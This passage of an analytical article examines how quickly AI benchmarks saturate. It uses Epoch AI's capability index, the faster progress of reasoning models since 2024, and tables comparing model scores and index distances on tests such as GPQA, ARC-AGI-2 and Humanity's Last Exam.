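which is the same as saying that the log-odds of success equal *a* times (*C* − *D*). A computer adjusts all the numbers together until the expected scores match the known ones as closely as possible.

Epoch AI's index links 41 benchmarks through models that took more than one of them, so no model has to take them all. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam for the AIME mathematics contest, so the second test must be much harder. Models that took both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath allow the same comparison between those two. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

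On this scale, the best available model has improved by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning models also started about 5 points above the non-reasoning trend, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. The index calculation does not use release dates, so it does not force the rise to be steady.

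Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this change of pace was real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and measured how well each predicted the later part. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three measures: the index, METR's task lengths and a combined mathematics score. Progress was two to three times as fast with reasoning models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

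Epoch AI notes that the three faster measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics tests, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on tests in other fields may not have sped up as much. Using an earlier and much less reliable method, Ho and colleagues also found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from April 2024. When they ran that method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

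A steady rise on the index can look like a sudden jump on one test. The table shows Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI models on two mathematics tests and on an earlier version of the index.

| Model | Release | Index | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 (version 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 129 | 6% | 0% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 47% | 1% |
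| o1 | December 2024 | 141 | 73% | 9% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 144 | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 91% | 27% |

Between August and December 2024, the index rose by 12 points, which was unusually fast. Over the same months, the score on OTIS Mock AIME went from 6% to 73%, while the score on FrontierMath barely moved. The gains differed because the models were reaching the level needed to solve the contest problems but were still well short of the level needed for FrontierMath.

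Scores rise from low to high over fewer index points when a benchmark's tasks are more alike in difficulty. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 18 index points on OTIS Mock AIME, judging by the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 21 points on ARC-AGI-1 and about 55 on WeirdML, based on distances given by Epoch AI.

| Test | Index points from 10% to 90% | Time at 6 points a year | Time at 14 points a year |
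|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | 18 | 3 years | 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21 | 3.4 years | 18 months |
| WeirdML | 55 | 9 years | 4 years |

The calculated climb time of 18 months for ARC-AGI-1 matches the actual time, but this is weak evidence for the method because Epoch AI fitted the curve partly to the same scores.

Differences in difficulty therefore change the length of a climb at least as much as the acceleration of 2024 did. For this reason, Ho and colleagues warn that several tests saturating in quick succession can give a misleading impression of speed. They also think the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. When every model scores near zero at a test's launch, the scores hardly limit how hard the test might be, so nobody can tell how far away saturation is.

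A single capability value per model also does not capture specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its capability value predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. A benchmark can therefore saturate earlier than the index predicts if a developer has worked on the skill it tests.

### Tests that have not saturated

Humanity's Last Exam has gone longer without being saturated than most recent tests. It came out in early 2025 as a harder successor to MMLU, with questions in subjects from chemistry to law. According to Lee, the best model scored 13.4% at that time, and Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7% by April 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a similar one-year gain of 30 points. In OpenAI's table of September 2026, where models may use tools, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score, 65.0%. Some of the rise from 44.7% to 65.0% may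 come from the tools, which Lee's figures probably exclude.

From early 2025 to early 2026, the odds of a correct answer rose about fivefold, close to the pace on SWE-bench Verified. If the odds kept rising at that rate, the score would pass 90% in about September 2027, some 32 months after the first score above 10%. Progress was much slower over the summer of 2026. The table compares Claude Fable 5, released in June, with the best score in OpenAI's table on six unsaturated tests and, for reference, on Tier 4 of FrontierMath.

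| Test | Claude Fable 5 | Best score by September 2026 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 63.8% | 65.0% | 1.05 |
| DeepSWE | 69.9% | 74.1% | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a computer's command line) | 44.5% | 57.9% | 1.7 |
| ExploitGym (attacks on known software flaws) | 28.4% | 42.4% | 1.9 |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 17.4% | 41.4% | 3.4 |
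| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.4% | 64.6% | 6.7 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 87.8% | 97.6% | 5.7 |

In the same three months, the odds rose almost sevenfold on one test and hardly at all on another. OpenAI chose the tests for this table, and its new model holds the record on all of them except Humanity's Last Exam, so the selection probably favours tests with large recent gains.

Some tests look unsaturated because their builders replaced them with new versions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Kaliaperumal, but only 37.3% on version 4.0. A single record of Terminal-Bench scores across both versions would show a fall, even though version 2.1 on its own looks close to saturation.

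Other benchmarks are too new to show how fast scores climb. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR launched in June 2026, models rebuild real programs from scratch. Some of the programs are tens of thousands of lines long, and the work can take up to several weeks. The best score in July was already 56%, so the early part of the climb is missing, as it was for GPQA. On EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, Epoch AI has seen little sign that they learn from experience, so scores may not have started to climb.

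Leaving out tests that models have not yet mastered makes the average climb look shorter, especially for recent tests. A test released in January 2025 can have a complete record by December 2026 only if models mastered it in under two years. On ARC-AGI-2 and Tier 4 of FrontierMath, both from 2025, scores took about a year to go from 10% to 90%. If Humanity's Last Exam takes 32 months, adding it raises the average for the three from one year to a year and a half. Counting only the 20 months or so that have passed would also understate the average, because the full climb will take at least that long.

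### Whether the climb is getting shorter

Fast saturation is not new. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding test from 2019, within 18 months. Kaliaperumal argues that tests now saturate faster, but his three examples don't show a trend. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, lasted about two years, MMLU about four, and SWE-bench Verified about two. GLUE also started close to what models could do, since Google's BERT already scored 80.5 on it in 2018.

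New tests might likewise saturate quickly because they start nearer to current ability. Their low first scores, like those on the ARC-AGI tests, don't suggest this, but test builders aim for low starting scores. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends between 0.1% and 10%, and cites advice from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, to write questions so hard that models three times as good would still score zero.

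A model that scores low on a test may be only a few index points away from scoring high, so index points measure the distance better than scores do. For each test, the table lists the index values of the best model available when the test came out and of the first models to pass 50% and 90%, with scores corrected for guessing and errors where possible.

| Test | Best model at release | First past 50% | First past 90% | Points from release to 50% | Points from 50% to 90% |
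|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (November 2023) | 126 | 136 (o1-preview) | 155 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 10 | 19 |
| SWE-bench Verified (August 2024) | 130 | 135 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 156 to 162 (between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5) | 5 | 21 to 27 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 143 | 155 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 12 | 6 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (July 2025) | 148 | 155 or 159 (GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro) | About 162 (Claude Fable 5) | 8 to 11 | 4 to 7 |

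The older and newer tests differ in the second half of the climb. On GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, it took about 20 index points or more, over 15 and 16 months. On ARC-AGI-2 and Tier 4, it took only 4 to 7 points, over 3 to 7 months. The index rose at roughly 10 to 20 points a year during this stretch on all four tests. The newer tests' halfway marks were no closer to the best model at release, at 8 to 12 points above it, compared with 5 and 10 for the older two.

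These distances are rough. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the models in the table are mostly 4 to 7 points wide, and the index is partly based on scores from some of the same tests. The first model to pass a mark may also be unusually good at that kind of task. The gap between about 20 points and about 6 is probably too large for such errors to explain, but the comparison covers only four tests.

Each explanation of the shorter climbs is therefore only partly right. Faster progress did shorten climbs. GPQA scores took 25 months from the benchmark's release to reach 90%, a rise of 29 index points. That matches a pace of 14 points a year, while at 6 points a year the climb would have taken nearly five years. But this speed-up began in 2024, and the index shows no second one of similar size up to the summer of 2026. Since 2024, the second half of a climb has shortened further, from more than a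 year to a few months, mostly because the tests' tasks are closer together in difficulty.

The way people now build tests may explain why. ARC Prize kept only those ARC-AGI-2 tasks that untrained people could solve and designed the test around what current models failed, which removed tasks at both ends of the range of difficulty. Every Tier 4 problem was meant to take a specialist weeks. The tasks in such tests are close in difficulty, so once a model can solve some of them, the rest are not much harder.
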